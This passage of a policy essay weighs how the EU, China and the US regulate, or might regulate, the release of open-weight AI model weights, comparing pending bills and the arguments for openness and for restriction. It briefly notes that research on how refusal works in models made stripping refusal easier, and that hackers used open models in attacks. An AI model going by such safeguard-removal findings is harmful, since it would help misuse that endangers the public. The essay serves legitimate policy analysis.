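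This limit is a reasonable way to identify models that might help with hacking or biological weapons, since those abilities tend to grow with scale, but it is a poor guide to other harms. Stable Diffusion, for example, is far below it.

A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues write that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users. They also write that China's rules for generative AI apply to both open and closed models but deal mostly with matters such as content control and intellectual property. These rules matter outside China too, because Chinese companies develop most of the leading open-weight models.

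The United States has no law specifically on releasing model weights. A Biden administration rule would have put some weights under export control, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to the Harvard Law Review. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models were not subject to these controls anyway, because nobody can contain them after publication. Oddly, the government used export law against a closed model whose weights never left Anthropic's servers, but has no comparable power over a model that anyone abroad can download.

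Even the action against Anthropic had an uncertain legal basis. Rozenshtein points out that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them.

A separate voluntary framework, based on an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, lets the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, and the Center for American Progress now calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The framework covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced ones. Read literally, that wording excludes most open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by several months.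 GLM-5.3 would probably not have qualified on its release, although it was good enough at writing exploits to worry governments.

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills on advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

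| Bill | Main requirement | Likely effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Could stop publication, the last point at which a refusal works |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent checks, but no binding federal safety standards | Depends mostly on the power to block |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government testing inside companies; safety standards; liability for unintended actions | Could stop publication; emergency orders to halt a model would not reach existing copies |

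The right-hand column is inferred from how the bills work, and exemptions or definitions could change it. Some duties suit closed models better. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to an official summary (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). But a developer that has published its weights may never hear of an incident on someone else's computer.

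Another bill, from July, has the same problem. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down its model in certain emergencies. Such an order would have worked on Fable 5, but an order to the developer of an open-weight model would have shut down only the developer's own service.

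Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so in mid-2028 at the earliest. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind closed ones, people will by then have had at least six months to download models as good as the best closed models of December 2026.

### Arguments over restricting release

A week after the order to Anthropic, Lambert and Xu (2026) argued against restrictions in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. They say open models are the only alternative to Anthropic and OpenAI for start-ups, universities and companies. They also say open-source software has given students something to learn on and let newcomers challenge monopolies, as Linux did with Windows.

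The order supports their point about concentrated power. One letter to one company cut off customers all over the world, while a business running Kimi K2.7 on its own machines could carry on. Open models are also useful in emergencies. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) draws on Hugging Face's experience in July to advise security teams to install an open model before they need it. These are good reasons to have capable open models available, but they do not show that every new model has to be open from the day it is finished, since an older one can serve as a backup.

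Research is also a strong reason to allow the publication of weights. Arditi and his colleagues needed access to a model's internals to find out how refusal works, and a ban on publishing weights would limit such studies mostly to people inside AI companies. However, their discovery also made it easier to remove refusal from models.

Lambert and Xu are less convincing when they argue that transparency makes open models safer, on the principle that many people looking at software will find its bugs. Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code. Outsiders can still find dangerous behaviour by testing, but malicious users will ignore any fix. Lambert and Xu accept that the security of the most capable open models is worth monitoring. They wrote two months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

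Their best argument is that if the United States restricted open models, the rest of the world would turn to Chinese ones, which many American start-ups already use. An American approval requirement would not have stopped the release of GLM and DeepSeek, the Chinese models that hackers used in the autumn of 2026. It would have applied to American models such as gpt-oss and Beam, which are less prominent in the known attacks. One country's rules on publishing open weights therefore achieve little unless the leading developers elsewhere accept similar ones. Rules for inference providers and cloud companies avoid part of this problem, because a government can apply them to any company operating in its territory, whoever made the model.

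Chinese developers are not necessarily opposed to such limits. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks on safety grounds. In the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues go further, arguing that developers who plan to publish weights should respond to warning signs at a lower level of capability, since they will have few ways of limiting misuse afterwards. It is uncertain whether other companies would follow. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that after OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks without presenting tests comparable to OpenAI's.

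They propose tiered standards instead of a ban. Developers and governments would share these standards, and more capable models would have to meet stricter conditions before release. Society would also need better defences, such as stronger security for power grids and screening of DNA orders. They add that a serious incident could turn the public against openness altogether, so supporters of openness have reason to want limits too.

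In the highest tier, some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. This would preserve much of the value for hospitals and researchers, but it relies on every recipient keeping the weights secret, and those of Meta's original LLaMA leaked. A safer option is to run a new model as a closed service for some months and publish the weights later. In that time, the developer could watch for misuse and defenders could fix the flaws the model finds. The developer could still cancel the release if something went badly wrong.
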